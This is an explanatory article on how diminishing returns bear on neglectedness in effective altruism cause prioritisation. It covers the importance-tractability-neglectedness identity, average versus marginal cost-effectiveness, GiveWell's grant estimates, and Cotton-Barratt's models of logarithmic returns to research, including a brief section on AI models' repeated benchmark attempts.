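# Diminishing returns and neglectedness in comparing causes

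## Why would a neglected cause be a better place for the next dollar?

Cause prioritisation means comparing whole problems, such as malaria, factory farming or the risks from advanced AI, to decide which should get more money and people. Most people who do this belong to effective altruism, a movement of people trying to do as much good as they can with limited means. They usually ask how much is at stake in a problem, how much progress extra effort would make, and how many resources the problem already gets. They call a cause with few resources neglected and one with many crowded. Other things equal, they tend to favour neglected causes.

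Two organisations say they prefer neglected causes, and both base the preference on diminishing returns. *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver of your impact*, by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that other people have probably already taken up the most promising work on a popular issue, so the 100th person on a problem is likely to make a "much larger difference" than the 10,000th. *Strategic Cause Selection*, by Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly named Open Philanthropy, states, "All else equal, we prefer causes that receive less attention from others," and adds that each dollar tends to go further in such causes.

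### The best opportunities go first

Marginal value is the good that the next unit of resources would do, given what people already spend on a cause. Returns diminish when each further unit does less good than the one before. In the standard illustration, fruit pickers start with what they can reach from the ground, then have to climb more for each later meal. *Want to do good?*, a chapter of the 80,000 Hours career guide, captions its graph of diminishing returns "economics 101".

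*Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) describes what Open Philanthropy would do if it could foresee every grant open to it over the next 50 years. It would rank the grants by expected good per dollar and fund them in that order until the money ran out. The last grant funded would set the "bar", the lowest cost-effectiveness it accepts. A funder with more money gets further down the same list and so has a lower bar. Marginal value falls purely because the best grants are funded first, even though no grant has become worse.

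That argument assumes that earlier funders picked well. If they had chosen projects at random, the next project chosen that way would be about as good as the last, and a careful newcomer would find many of the best ones still unfunded. Feng, who thinks that returns in many fields rise before they fall, states explicitly that the assumption of diminishing returns holds if people are rational and use up the most productive opportunities first.

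Funders plan as though returns diminish. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment for the year from $175 million to $1 billion for charities recommended by GiveWell, a research group that looks for cost-effective, well-evidenced global health programmes. According to *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), the funder is lowering its bar for global health and wellbeing as it scales up, from about 2,000x to about 1,000x, where 1x is the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. GiveWell had already cut its own bar that year from 8x to 6x, measured in different units. These figures are based on funders' estimates of their own future options, so they are evidence of what grantmakers expect, not a measurement of returns. Coefficient Giving also warned other donors that money given through GiveWell would do less good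 at the margin than in the previous couple of years.

### How fast marginal value falls

Returns can diminish slowly or sharply. Berger and Favaloro illustrate this with two invented charities. The first $10 million for distributing bednets might achieve 1,100x and the next $10 million 1,000x, because the charity can move on to a region with slightly less malaria. For research into new malaria treatments, the first $10 million might achieve 2,000x and the next only 500x, because there may not be enough qualified researchers to hire.

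One formula covers both cases:

marginal value = k / R^η

Here R is the resources the cause already gets, k is a constant that is larger for more promising causes, and η (eta) is the curvature, which sets how fast marginal value falls as R grows. Doubling resources divides marginal value by 2^η. Economists call this curve isoelastic because a given percentage rise in spending always produces the same percentage fall in marginal value.

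With η = 0, returns are constant, and the billionth dollar does as much good as the first. With η = 0.5, doubling spending divides marginal value by about 1.4. Total good grows with the square root of spending, so a field must quadruple its budget to double the good it does. With η = 1, doubling spending halves marginal value. Total good grows with the logarithm of spending, so going from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion.

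The value of income is a familiar case of η = 1. When it explained its method in 2021, Open Philanthropy assumed that a 1% raise is worth the same to everyone, which makes a dollar worth 100 times as much to someone with a hundredth of the income.

The formula follows from the ranked list if good opportunities become scarcer in a particular way. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that cost-effectiveness follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few opportunities are far better than most. The amount of money that a field can absorb at cost-effectiveness x or better is then proportional to 1/x^α, where a larger α means that the supply of opportunities grows faster as x falls. It follows that the cost-effectiveness of the last opportunity after spending R is proportional to 1/R^(1/α), so η = 1/α. For example, if a funder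 can place twice as much money by halving the cost-effectiveness it requires, returns are logarithmic; if it can place four times as much, η is 0.5.

The right value of η for a given field is an empirical question, and the values in use vary widely. If the instalments in Berger and Favaloro's example are the first that each charity ever receives, the formula fits the bednets with η of about 0.07 and the malaria research with about 0.68. The forum post reports that Open Philanthropy modelled GiveWell's returns in 2021 with η = 0.375 and later described its default assumption for grantmaking as logarithmic. 80,000 Hours also holds that returns diminish "approximately logarithmically". Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* starts from a similar result for research problems of unknown difficulty.

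The formula breaks down when spending is close to zero. If η is 1 or more, it implies that the first dollar ever spent on a problem would do infinite good, as a commenter on the forum post pointed out. People who score causes therefore need to assume some minimum level of existing spending. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* recommends assuming that somebody is already putting at least $1 million into the problem, unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

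### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The same framework splits the good done by an extra dollar into three factors:

- importance = good done / share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the factors cancels their shared terms and leaves the good done per extra dollar. This breakdown is an identity that holds for every cause, whatever its returns look like, so it gives no reason by itself to favour neglected causes.

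The last factor, neglectedness, is 1/R. An extra $100,000 is a 1% increase for a field that gets $10 million a year, and a 0.01% increase for a field that gets $1 billion. Only tractability reflects how good the remaining opportunities are. Combining the identity with the curvature formula shows that, for causes of a given importance, tractability must be proportional to R^(1−η). It stays the same as a field grows only when η = 1. When η is lower, a crowded field solves more of its problem with each 1% increase than it did when it was small, which offsets some of its disadvantage.

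So the claim that neglected causes are better, other things equal, assumes logarithmic returns if tractability is one of the things held equal. If returns diminish more slowly than that, tractability is not equal, and a scorer who treats it as equal gives neglectedness too much credit. *Against neglectedness*, a critique of 80,000 Hours' method, makes this objection, calling the heuristic "insensitive to the slope of diminishing returns" even though its relevance depends on that slope.

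In practice the mistake is easy to make, because tractability is typically the hardest factor to score, according to 80,000 Hours. In *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2024), an account of Open Philanthropy's methods, Oehlsen reports that many candidate causes land in a "vague, middling range" on tractability. A scorer who cannot tell two causes apart on this factor will tend to give them the same score, which amounts to choosing η = 1, perhaps without noticing.

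*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* describes replacing a qualitative tractability score with the share of a problem that doubling the resources spent on it would solve, perhaps 10% to 100% where progress is easy and 1% where it is slow. The last dollar of a doubling does less good than the first. With logarithmic returns, the whole doubling achieves about 69% of what it would if every dollar did as much good as the first. This discount is the same for all causes with logarithmic returns, so it doesn't change their ranking.

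### Two causes, $10 million and $1 billion

Suppose two causes are equally important and have the same k, but one receives $10 million a year and the other $1 billion. The value of the next dollar in each cause depends on η.

| Curvature (η) | A doubling divides marginal value by | Next dollar in the $10 million cause, relative to the $1 billion cause | Tractability of the $1 billion cause, relative to the $10 million cause |
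|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | the same | 100 times |
| 0.375 | 1.3 | 5.6 times | 18 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1 | 2 | 100 times | the same |

A hundredfold gap in funding can thus mean a hundredfold gap in marginal value or no gap at all. 80,000 Hours scores causes on a scale where two points stand for a factor of ten, and its rubric gives 8 points for neglectedness to a cause with $10 million and 4 to a cause with $1 billion. The organisation starts to be reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another when it leads by four points. With η = 0.5, though, the less-funded cause should score two points lower on tractability, which cuts its lead to two points. 80,000 Hours would treat that as a close call.

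Real causes also differ in importance, so how quickly returns diminish can change which cause ranks higher. Coefficient Giving notes that cancer causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis and gets about 100 times as much research funding, over $80 billion a year against $800 million. Suppose, crudely, that the two diseases differ only in deaths and funding. With η = 1, the next research dollar does 12.5 times as much good in tuberculosis as in cancer. With η = 0.5, it does 1.25 times as much, a difference too small to trust. Below about 0.45, cancer becomes the better choice, and with constant returns (η = 0), a dollar does eight times as much good there.

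The largest claims for neglectedness are the most sensitive to how quickly returns diminish. 80,000 Hours says that some issues get thousands of times fewer resources than others of similar importance, and infers that work on them is thousands of times more effective "if all else is held constant". The inference is valid because "all else" includes the effect of doubling an issue's resources. But if η = 0.5, a thousandfold gap in resources makes work on the neglected issue only about 32 times more effective. 80,000 Hours also applies its own discount, for other reasons. Multiplying its figures for importance and neglectedness gives a 10,000-fold spread between issues, but it suggests acting as though the spread were closer to 1,000-fold.

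A neglected cause's advantage also shrinks as it receives more money. With logarithmic returns, the first extra $10 million for the small cause cuts its advantage over the $1 billion cause from 100 times to 50, and by the time its budget reaches $100 million, the advantage is 10 times. For example, philanthropists spent about $10–15 million a year on lead poisoning before 2024, when Coefficient Giving launched a fund that put in $42 million in its first year and more than tripled the rate of spending. If returns there are logarithmic, the next dollar now does less than a third as much good as it did before.

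### What people mean by "neglected"

In the identity, neglectedness means only that a cause has few resources, but counting those resources takes some judgement. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort. For example, few people work specifically on preventing ageing, but a great deal of biomedical research contributes to it. 80,000 Hours leaves that research out of neglectedness and rates tractability lower to compensate. Oehlsen counts "relevant" spending, meaning money that goes through channels Open Philanthropy might itself fund, which typically excludes private investment and basic research. The count also depends on how broadly the cause is defined. Malaria has a smaller budget than global health, but it is also a smaller problem, so 80,000 Hours insists on assessing scale and neglectedness together, using the same definition of the problem for both.

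Often, though, people call a cause neglected when they mean that it gets less than it deserves. Coefficient Giving asks whether a cause already receives "adequate" attention and resources, and adequacy depends on the size of the problem. Oehlsen divides spending by burden, and puts philanthropic spending on lead at 45 cents for each year of healthy life lost to it, two orders of magnitude below the figure for malaria or tuberculosis. This ratio is useful as a quick screen, but it is a mistake to use it as the neglectedness term in the identity, because it already includes importance and the scorer would then multiply by importance again. 80,000 Hours cites this kind of double counting as a reason for having a quantitative version of its framework.

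"Neglected" can also mean that other funders undervalue the beneficiaries. By Oehlsen's figures, American animal shelters and rescue groups raise roughly $431 for each animal they take in, while groups that campaign for farm animals in the United States raise about one cent for each animal farmed. 80,000 Hours concludes from cases like this that someone who cares about a group X times more than the average person does should expect about X times the impact, by their own values, from working on its behalf. This argument depends much less on exactly how fast returns diminish. Suppose other funders have supported every cause until the next dollar would do equal good in each, by their values. If they undervalue one group by a factor of ten, the next dollar for that group does ten times as much good as a dollar elsewhere in the eyes of someone who values the group fully, however steeply returns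 fell before that point. The argument does assume that the other funders chose sensibly, and that the newcomer disagrees with them about values rather than lacking facts they know.

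## Why is a cause's average record a poor guide to the next dollar?

A field's average cost-effectiveness is all the good it has done divided by everything spent on it. Donors who use that figure to value a new donation assume that the next dollar will do as much good as the average past dollar. The next dollar will do less if earlier funders took the best opportunities first.

Suppose a field has spent $1 billion since it began and has gained 1 million years of healthy life, at an average cost of $1,000 each. Suppose also that its returns are logarithmic, counting from the point when it had spent $1 million:

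life-years gained = A × ln(total spending / $1 million)

Total spending has grown 1,000-fold since that point, and ln(1,000) is about 6.9, so A must be about 145,000. Marginal value is A divided by total spending, or about one life-year for every $6,900. A donor who relied on the average would expect nearly seven times as much good as the money would do.

The size of the error depends on the curvature, η. With logarithmic returns it also depends on where the curve starts, which is often a guess. When η is below 1 and the average covers all spending from the first dollar, the cost of the next life-year is the average cost per life-year divided by (1 − η). If η is negative, returns are rising, and the average understates what the next dollar will achieve.

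| Returns | Cost of the next life-year when the average is $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Rising (η = −1) | $500 |
| Constant (η = 0) | $1,000 |
| Square-root (η = 0.5) | $2,000 |
| Logarithmic (η = 1), from a start at $100 million | $2,300 |
| Logarithmic (η = 1), from a start at $1 million | $6,900 |

Averages can also rank two fields in the wrong order. A younger field might have spent only $10 million, at an average of $2,000 per life-year, with logarithmic returns from the same $1 million start. Its next life-year would cost about $4,600, which is less than the next one would cost in the older field, even though the older field has the lower average cost.

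### When the average is too pessimistic

Some work achieves nothing until enough people or money are behind it. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, give the example of a farmer whose field is littered with rocks that take two people to lift. One worker alone moves none, so a farmer who judged the next worker by the first one's output would never hire a second, even though two could move the rocks. Similarly, a campaign to change a law might achieve nothing with its first $9 million and then succeed with the tenth. Looking at the most recent dollar instead of the average doesn't help, because the ninth million achieved nothing either.

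Set-up costs can have the same effect. If a charity spends $2 million to get started and then $1 million to treat 1,000 patients, its average cost is $3,000 per patient, but the next patient costs only $1,000. Šimčikas (2019) notes in *List of ways in which cost-effectiveness estimates can be misleading* that these sunk costs aren't directly relevant to whether to keep funding the charity, though they matter to someone who wants to found a similar one in another country.

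Šimčikas also describes a group of volunteers who do a lot of good on a small budget for snacks. Their impact per dollar looks very high, but doubling the snack budget wouldn't double their impact. Similarly, a charity that can't find people to hire can't turn more money into more work of the same quality, even though its past spending may have been excellent value.

### Where people make the mistake

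Côté and Steuwer accuse charity evaluators of "myopic marginalism". In the crude version, an evaluator divides a programme's total benefit by its total cost and predicts that the next dollar will do about as well. A better version divides the latest change in benefits by the latest change in costs. They say effective altruists use the crude version, and cite GiveWell's work as an example.

Medical researchers also sometimes confuse the two figures. *The cost and cost-effectiveness of whole-exome and whole-genome sequencing*, a systematic review of genetic testing studies, found one study that confused the average cost per diagnosis with the incremental ratio, which is an option's extra cost divided by its extra benefit. Four other studies reported the cost per diagnosis with and without sequencing, but not the cost of each additional diagnosis.

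Average and marginal costs can differ greatly. Suppose an old test costs $1,000 per patient and diagnoses 20 patients in every 100, while a new one costs $3,000 and diagnoses 30. The new test costs $10,000 per diagnosis on average. But a health service that already has the old test would spend an extra $200,000 per 100 patients to get ten more diagnoses, or $20,000 for each additional diagnosis.

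### How GiveWell estimates the margin

GiveWell (2021) explains the distinction with an invented example about bednets. A charity could spend $1 million in the areas with the most malaria and save 200 lives, at $5,000 each. Another $2 million, spent in areas with less malaria, would save 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The whole programme would cost about $6,700 per life on average, but anyone who gave after the first $1 million would be paying $8,000 per life.

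GiveWell therefore estimates the value of separate "funding opportunities", typically one programme in one country or region. In March 2024 it made two grants to the same malaria medicine programme: $9.9 million for Borno, in Nigeria, at about $3,500 per life saved, and $2 million for Togo, at about $6,500. Together the grants cost about $3,800 per life saved, which is close to the figure for Borno but far too low for Togo. So Côté and Steuwer's criticism doesn't apply very well to how GiveWell chooses grants. But each of GiveWell's estimates is still an average over a block of money, and the last dollar may do less good than the first.

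This criticism fits GiveWell's public figures better. Its page on top charities lists the average cost per life saved for grants made from 2022 to 2024, ranging from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for bednets. GiveWell warns that the charity with the lowest average isn't necessarily the best place to give, because it may have no more good opportunities to fund. It publishes averages anyway because a truly marginal figure would keep changing and be hard to define. For instance, a charity might plan to spend its next $5 million in Burkina Faso and the $5 million after that in Chad. If GiveWell expected other donors to give $7.5 million, the marginal dollar would go to Chad, and GiveWell would never show the figure for Burkina Faso, even though donors' money would be paying for the work there.

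A donation can also have its effect at a different charity than the one that receives it. In another of GiveWell's examples, GiveWell has $15 million to allocate and would put $5 million into vitamin A supplements and $10 million into bednets, which could use $20 million. If a donor gives $50 for supplements, GiveWell can move $50 of its own money to bednets. The donor has in effect funded bednets, so the supplement programme's record, average or marginal, doesn't measure the donation's effect.

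### Progress that would have come anyway

A donor to research also has to ask what would happen without the donation. If nobody funds a project this year, someone may well fund it later. Cotton-Barratt points out that the average value of research would be the relevant figure only if work that researchers skipped now could never happen. Usually, an extra dollar makes progress arrive sooner.

Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with medicine. Suppose investment in medical research grows by 3% a year and the research adds about six months to healthy life expectancy every decade. That is 0.6 months a year, so each 3% increase in investment adds about 0.6 months. If returns are logarithmic, a 3% increase will add the same amount however large the field becomes.

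When a field's spending has long grown at 3% a year, one year's budget is roughly 3% of everything it has ever spent. A donor who paid for an extra year of research would therefore bring medicine forward by about a year, and people would at first have 0.6 months more healthy life than they would have had otherwise. If other funders carried on as before, the donor's contribution would become a smaller share of the total, and this lead would shrink to 0.3 months after about 23 years. The donor should count the benefit of the lead while it lasts, not a permanent gain of 0.6 months.

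The calculation is simpler for a problem with a single solution, such as finding a malaria vaccine. Cotton-Barratt estimates that an extra dollar today brings the solution forward by 1/R(n) years, where n is the year researchers would otherwise have found it and R(n) is the field's budget that year. Suppose the solution would save 100,000 life-years every year. If the field's budget in the year of discovery is $50 million, an extra $1 million now brings the solution forward by about a week and saves 2,000 life-years, at $500 each. If that budget is $5 billion, the same $1 million brings the solution forward by less than two hours and saves only 20 life-years, at $50,000 each.

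The donation also frees money that would have paid for the final stretch of research. Cotton-Barratt thinks that including this benefit will rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two. The bigger uncertainty is how other funders will respond. The model assumes that they will ignore the donation, but it might attract them to the problem or persuade them that their money is no longer needed.

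The argument doesn't apply to work that is useful only for a limited time. Cotton-Barratt's example is breaking a cipher to read one message, using a technique nobody expects to need again. If the message matters only this week, a solution next year is worth nothing, and a donor who makes the difference between success and failure gets credit for the whole benefit.

### Future resources count too

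In the vaccine example, the value of a dollar today depended on the field's budget in the year of discovery, which might be decades away. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, writes that people need to consider potential future contributions when they judge how neglected a cause is. Two causes that each get $10 million this year are not equally neglected if one will still get $10 million in 2040 and the other will get $1 billion.

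Feng gives a separate reason to favour neglected causes. If other people are unlikely to put much into an area later, they are less likely to duplicate what a donor does there now. That would be true even if returns didn't diminish. But it depends on a forecast, and a small budget today is only weak evidence of a small budget later.

A field's growth rate helps with the forecast. Suppose two problems are alike in benefit and difficulty, and researchers have spent $100 million on each so far. Spending on one has been growing by 2% a year and on the other by 10%. If both trends continue, Cotton-Barratt's model implies that the next dollar does nearly five times as much good in the slow-growing field, because others will take longer to catch up with the work it pays for. The fields' annual budgets, about $2 million and $9 million, already reflect most of that difference, which a comparison of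 the $100 million totals would miss. A donor couldn't tell from either the budgets or the totals that a government was about to multiply one of the budgets by ten.

### Estimating marginal value directly

People comparing causes may not need a neglectedness score if they can directly estimate how much good the next dollar will do. With that estimate, they don't need to know the size of the whole problem or how much everyone else spends on it. GiveWell, for example, can compare Borno with Togo without working out the world's total malaria burden. A direct estimate also doesn't assume that returns diminish, so it still works in cases like the farmer's rocks. Anyone who can fill in all three factors of the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework has already estimated marginal value. Oesterheld likewise argues that the amount already invested in a cause matters only as a proxy for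 whether more resources would fund promising work.

In favour of the shortcut, for many problems nobody has a useful intuition about what another $1,000 would do. It is easier to estimate what a solution would be worth, what people are spending now, and very roughly how much more work a solution might take. Cotton-Barratt does this for nuclear fusion. The inputs are a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, current spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level. The formula is:

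good per dollar = chance of success × annual benefit / (annual spending × ln(100))

This gives about $22 of benefit per dollar spent. The hardest input to guess is how much more research the problem needs, but the formula uses the logarithm of that amount, so a wrong guess has a limited effect on the result. If a 50% chance of success required 10,000 times the present total of research instead of 100 times, the estimate would fall only to about $11.

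Cotton-Barratt thinks the modelling assumptions usually throw the estimate off by no more than a factor of two or three. That is accurate enough to separate causes that differ a hundredfold, but not twofold. The formula also doesn't settle whether a solution is possible. Fusion research, for example, returns 43 cents on the dollar if the true chance of success is 1% instead of 50%.

Direct estimates have problems of their own. They favour work whose results are easy to measure, and the option with the highest estimate is often the one the evaluator has overrated most. Šimčikas compares this to weighing ten identical objects on inaccurate scales and picking the one that seems heaviest. The overrating gets worse the less the evaluator knows about each option, so a direct estimate based mainly on guesses may be no better than the shortcut.

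The two methods can be used at different stages. According to Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness*, the funder first identifies the broad causes that seem most promising, then compares grants within each by expected impact per dollar. Counting existing resources is most useful at the first stage, when a donor has many causes to compare and little detail about any of them. Once a donor has a specific grant in mind, they can learn more from what it would pay for than from the size of the field.

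## Why might returns to research be logarithmic?

The usual default for research is logarithmic returns (η = 1). Cotton-Barratt made the main theoretical case for it in a series of posts in 2014 and 2015 for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group. His argument starts from our ignorance of how hard research problems are. Nobody knows how much work an economical fusion reactor will take, even to within a factor of ten, whereas anyone could roughly estimate the cost of giving every child a laptop.

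### One problem of unknown difficulty

Suppose researchers will solve a problem completely once they have spent a total of D dollars on it, and that their work achieves nothing before then. If they knew D, they would know which payment would solve the problem. Since they don't, every dollar has some chance of being the one that reaches D.

Cotton-Barratt has in mind problems so uncertain that nobody would put more than about a 30% chance on D lying within any particular tenfold range, such as $10 million to $100 million. Beliefs this vague form a wide, smooth curve when plotted against the logarithm of D. The model replaces that curve with a flat box, which runs from x, the least that could plausibly solve the problem, to y, the most it could plausibly take. Inside the box, D is as likely to fall between $10 million and $20 million as between $1 billion and $2 billion. Statisticians call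 this a log-uniform distribution. The chance that z is enough money is the share of the box that lies below z:

chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

The slope of this curve is the chance that the next dollar solves the problem:

chance from the next dollar = 1 / (z × ln(y/x))

Suppose the spending needed to solve a problem is between $1 million and $10 billion, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. That range covers four factors of ten, so researchers have a 25% chance of success by the time they have spent $10 million, 50% by $100 million and 75% by $1 billion. Returns are logarithmic because each doubling of total spending adds about 7.5 percentage points, whether it costs $1 million or $1 billion, and halves the amount that an extra dollar adds to the chance of success.

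Real beliefs never form a perfect box, but in Cotton-Barratt's example the box is off by not much more than a factor of two over the central range. The box fits badly if people know that any solution must include a large, predictable expense.

### After money has failed to solve it

The formula above describes beliefs before any work starts. A donor who arrives later also knows that the first z dollars weren't enough. Cutting off the part of the box below z and rescaling the rest gives a higher figure:

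chance from the next dollar, after z without success = 1 / (z × (ln y − ln z))

The problem might also be impossible to solve. In the comments on the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, which also presents the model, Cotton-Barratt advises multiplying the model's estimate by the probability that a solution exists. That probability falls as money is spent without finding one. If it starts at 50%, it falls to 43% after $10 million without success, 33% after $100 million and 20% after $1 billion.

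The table gives the chance that the next $100,000 solves the problem, using the same box as before.

| Spent so far | Judged before any work | After failure so far, if a solution surely exists | After failure so far, if a solution had a 50% chance of existing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 920 | 1 in 690 | 1 in 1,600 |
| $100 million | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 14,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 92,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 115,000 |

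The last two columns apply to a donor choosing today, and neither is exactly logarithmic. If both problems are certain to have solutions, the next dollar is 33 times as likely to succeed at the $10 million problem as at the $1 billion one, so η is about 0.76. The $1 billion problem has used up three-quarters of its box, so its solution can't be very far away. The ratio is 71 if there was a 50% chance at the start that no solution exists, and it approaches 100 as that chance increases, so returns are closest to logarithmic for problems that probably can't be solved.

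Once spending passes about $3.7 billion, the chance that the next dollar brings success starts to rise, because the model treats success by $10 billion as certain. This rise results from the box's sharp upper edge, so it isn't a reason to favour problems that have already received billions of dollars.

Someone with no idea of the scale of D could avoid the edge by starting with a distribution that looks the same at every scale. Once z has been spent without success, this becomes a Pareto distribution, and the chance of success from the next dollar is α/z, where a higher α means an easier problem. Returns are then exactly logarithmic. With α = 0.145, the next $100,000 has a 1 in 690 chance of success at $10 million, as in the box, but only 1 in 69,000 at $1 billion.

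But α is hard to guess, and Cotton-Barratt thinks people may find it easier to name an upper limit for D. A Pareto distribution also implies that the problem is certainly solvable and that a solution might arrive at any minute. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had proposed the distribution for artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they were predicting when people would have a clear idea of how much further progress was needed, which is a narrower question than when AGI will arrive. When a reader of the Global Priorities Project post asked whether the difficulty of any set of solved problems had followed a Pareto distribution, Cotton-Barratt answered that the post wasn't really defending the distribution.

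### How uncertainty changes a donor's impact

In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, finm (2024) explains that a donor can go badly wrong by using a single best guess for D, the total funding needed to solve a problem, instead of a distribution. Suppose the best guess is $100 million, other funders will spend $80 million before some deadline, and a new group of donors can add $40 million. If the best guess were exactly right, the new money would turn certain failure into certain success. If D is instead distributed uniformly on a log scale from $1 million to $10 billion, the new money raises the chance of success by ln(120/80) / ln(10,000), or 4.4 percentage points.

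Replying to finm, Cotton-Barratt pointed out that a best guess can also make work look worse than it is. If other funders were going to spend $40 million and the group could donate another $20 million, the best guess would imply that the donation was worthless. The box still gives 4.4 points, because the problem might be easier than expected.

The model also gives a rough test of whether a problem has received enough money. Cotton-Barratt considers a sole funder who can either spend a dollar on research now or keep it for a year and earn interest. Spending it now has a k/z chance of bringing the solution a year sooner, where z is total spending so far and k depends on how hard the problem might be. If a year of the solution is worth B and the interest rate is i, the two choices are equally good when total spending reaches kB/i. Assuming 3% interest and at least a 50% chance of success before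 research reaches 1,000 times the work done so far, that total is about twice the annual benefit. A solution worth $1 billion a year would therefore justify about $2 billion of research in total, and a problem that had received much less would be underfunded.

### A field of many problems

Work on a single all-or-nothing problem has logarithmic returns only in expectation. The actual record shows no progress for years and then complete success. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt argues that a field with many different problems should show roughly logarithmic returns in its actual record too. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had already inferred such a law from data on scientific discoveries, Cotton-Barratt notes, but this argument derives it from three assumptions about a field:

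- The difficulty of its problems is spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude.
- Harder problems are, on average, neither more nor less valuable than easier ones.
- No single discovery is worth far more than all the others.

Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, and that solving each group of ten brings roughly the same benefit. Researchers who start with the cheapest problems will spend $10 million on the first ten, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last ten. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore adds roughly the same benefit.

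Researchers who also know what each solution is worth can do better by working in order of benefit per dollar. As long as benefits vary less than costs, the costs mostly determine that order, and returns are still roughly logarithmic. Halving the required benefit per dollar makes problems twice as hard worth funding, and these take about twice as much money. That meets the condition for logarithmic returns in *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*. In the comments on that post, Cotton-Barratt at first thought the two models assumed different distributions, then accepted that they matched.

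If researchers can't tell easy problems from hard ones, they might put equal effort into all of them at once. They would still solve the easiest first, but by then they would have put as much effort into every other problem.

Cotton-Barratt compares these approaches using a field of 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes 1 unit of resources to solve and each of the others takes 1.05 times as much as the one before, so the hardest takes 125. Solving all 100 takes about 2,610 units. (The post gives 2,484, which leaves out the hardest problem.) The easiest problems give the most value per unit of resources.

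| Units spent | Problems solved, easiest first | Problems solved, all in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 1 |
| 200 | 49 | 16 |
| 400 | 62 | 33 |
| 800 | 76 | 51 |
| 1,600 | 90 | 73 |
| 2,610 | 100 | 100 |

Researchers who tackle the problems from easiest to hardest solve 13 or 14 more each time total effort doubles, from 100 units up to 1,600. Researchers who work on the problems in parallel solve 15, 17, 18 and then 22 more over the same doublings, so their returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically. Cotton-Barratt calculates that parallel progress slows by a factor of 1.4 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, whereas logarithmic returns would slow it by a factor of 2. With 200 problems instead of 100, the factor is 1.9.

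Parallel work remains effective late in a field's development because researchers have fewer problems left to divide their effort among. Cotton-Barratt doubts that most real fields behave like this, since the number of questions people are working on usually grows with the field. A possible exception is the classification of finite simple groups, in which mathematicians set out to complete a definite list.

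### Where the many-problems model breaks down

In the 100-problem field, the logarithmic pattern fails at both very low and very high spending. Even the easiest problem costs something, so marginal value can't rise without limit as spending approaches zero. If researchers start with the easiest problems, marginal value after R units is 20/(20 + R) of its initial level. It halves by 20 units, where η is about 0.5, and η reaches 0.9 only at about 180 units. Cotton-Barratt reports that Roland Wagner-Döbler found a similar, square-root pattern in young fields. At high spending, the problems run out, and researchers who have spent 1,600 units can solve only ten more, however much money they get.

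So two fields with the same budget can have very different values of η, depending on how far each has got through its problems. A donor can't work out η from the budgets alone.

Changing the assumptions also changes η, even in the middle range. If each tenfold range of difficulty contains twice as many problems as the range below it, η falls to about 0.77. If it contains half as many, η rises to about 1.4. Something like the first case may apply to grantmakers. In the exchange about Pareto-distributed opportunities, Cotton-Barratt suggested that there may be many chances to fund mediocre research, especially for a funder who advertises that they will pay for it.

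The link between difficulty and benefit matters just as much. If a problem 100 times harder is typically ten times as valuable, η is 0.5. Cotton-Barratt notes that in some fields the simplest breakthroughs bring the biggest benefits, in which case η is above 1. If one discovery is worth more than everything else in the field, progress will come in a single jump, and the model of one problem with unknown difficulty fits better.

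### Repeated attempts by AI models

AI models provide a small-scale version of such a field, because researchers can have a model attempt the same set of problems thousands of times and count the successes. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a particular problem on each try, about seven tries halve the chance that it is still unsolved, and seven more halve it again. Progress is much slower across a set of problems of mixed difficulty. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives a rule that the share of such a set still unsolved after n tries is proportional to 1/n^α. If α is 0.5, each halving takes four times as many tries as the one before. Progress slows because the model quickly solves the easy problems and is left with the hard ones, even though no individual problem follows this curve.

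*DecompRL* (2026) starts with a formula that other researchers have often found to fit the share of problems solved after a given number of tries, and derives the spread of difficulty that would produce it. The formula gives a curve that, plotted against the logarithm of the number of tries, is nearly straight in the middle and flattens at both ends. While between about 10% and 80% of the problems are solved, the formula implies that each doubling of the number of tries adds at least about half as much as it does at the steepest point. This supports Cotton-Barratt's mechanism, in which a wide spread of difficulty can by itself produce nearly logarithmic returns.

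It is much weaker evidence that real research fields have such a spread. Benchmark designers may create the spread themselves by choosing problems that vary in difficulty without being too easy or too hard, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) suggests, but nobody selects the open problems in cancer research that way.

### Do problems differ much in tractability?

Thomas Kwa argued in 2022 that, if returns are logarithmic, most problems people seriously consider lie within a 100-fold range of tractability, measured by the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. Lizka's *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), a guide to mistakes in rough estimates of importance, tractability and neglectedness, summarises the reasoning. Suppose that doubling the resources solves 10% of a normal problem. For a problem ten times less tractable, a doubling would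 solve only 1%, so solving 10% would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. That much would surely solve more than 10% of most problems that are solvable at all. At the other extreme, a single doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable than normal, and people rarely find an important problem like that still unsolved.

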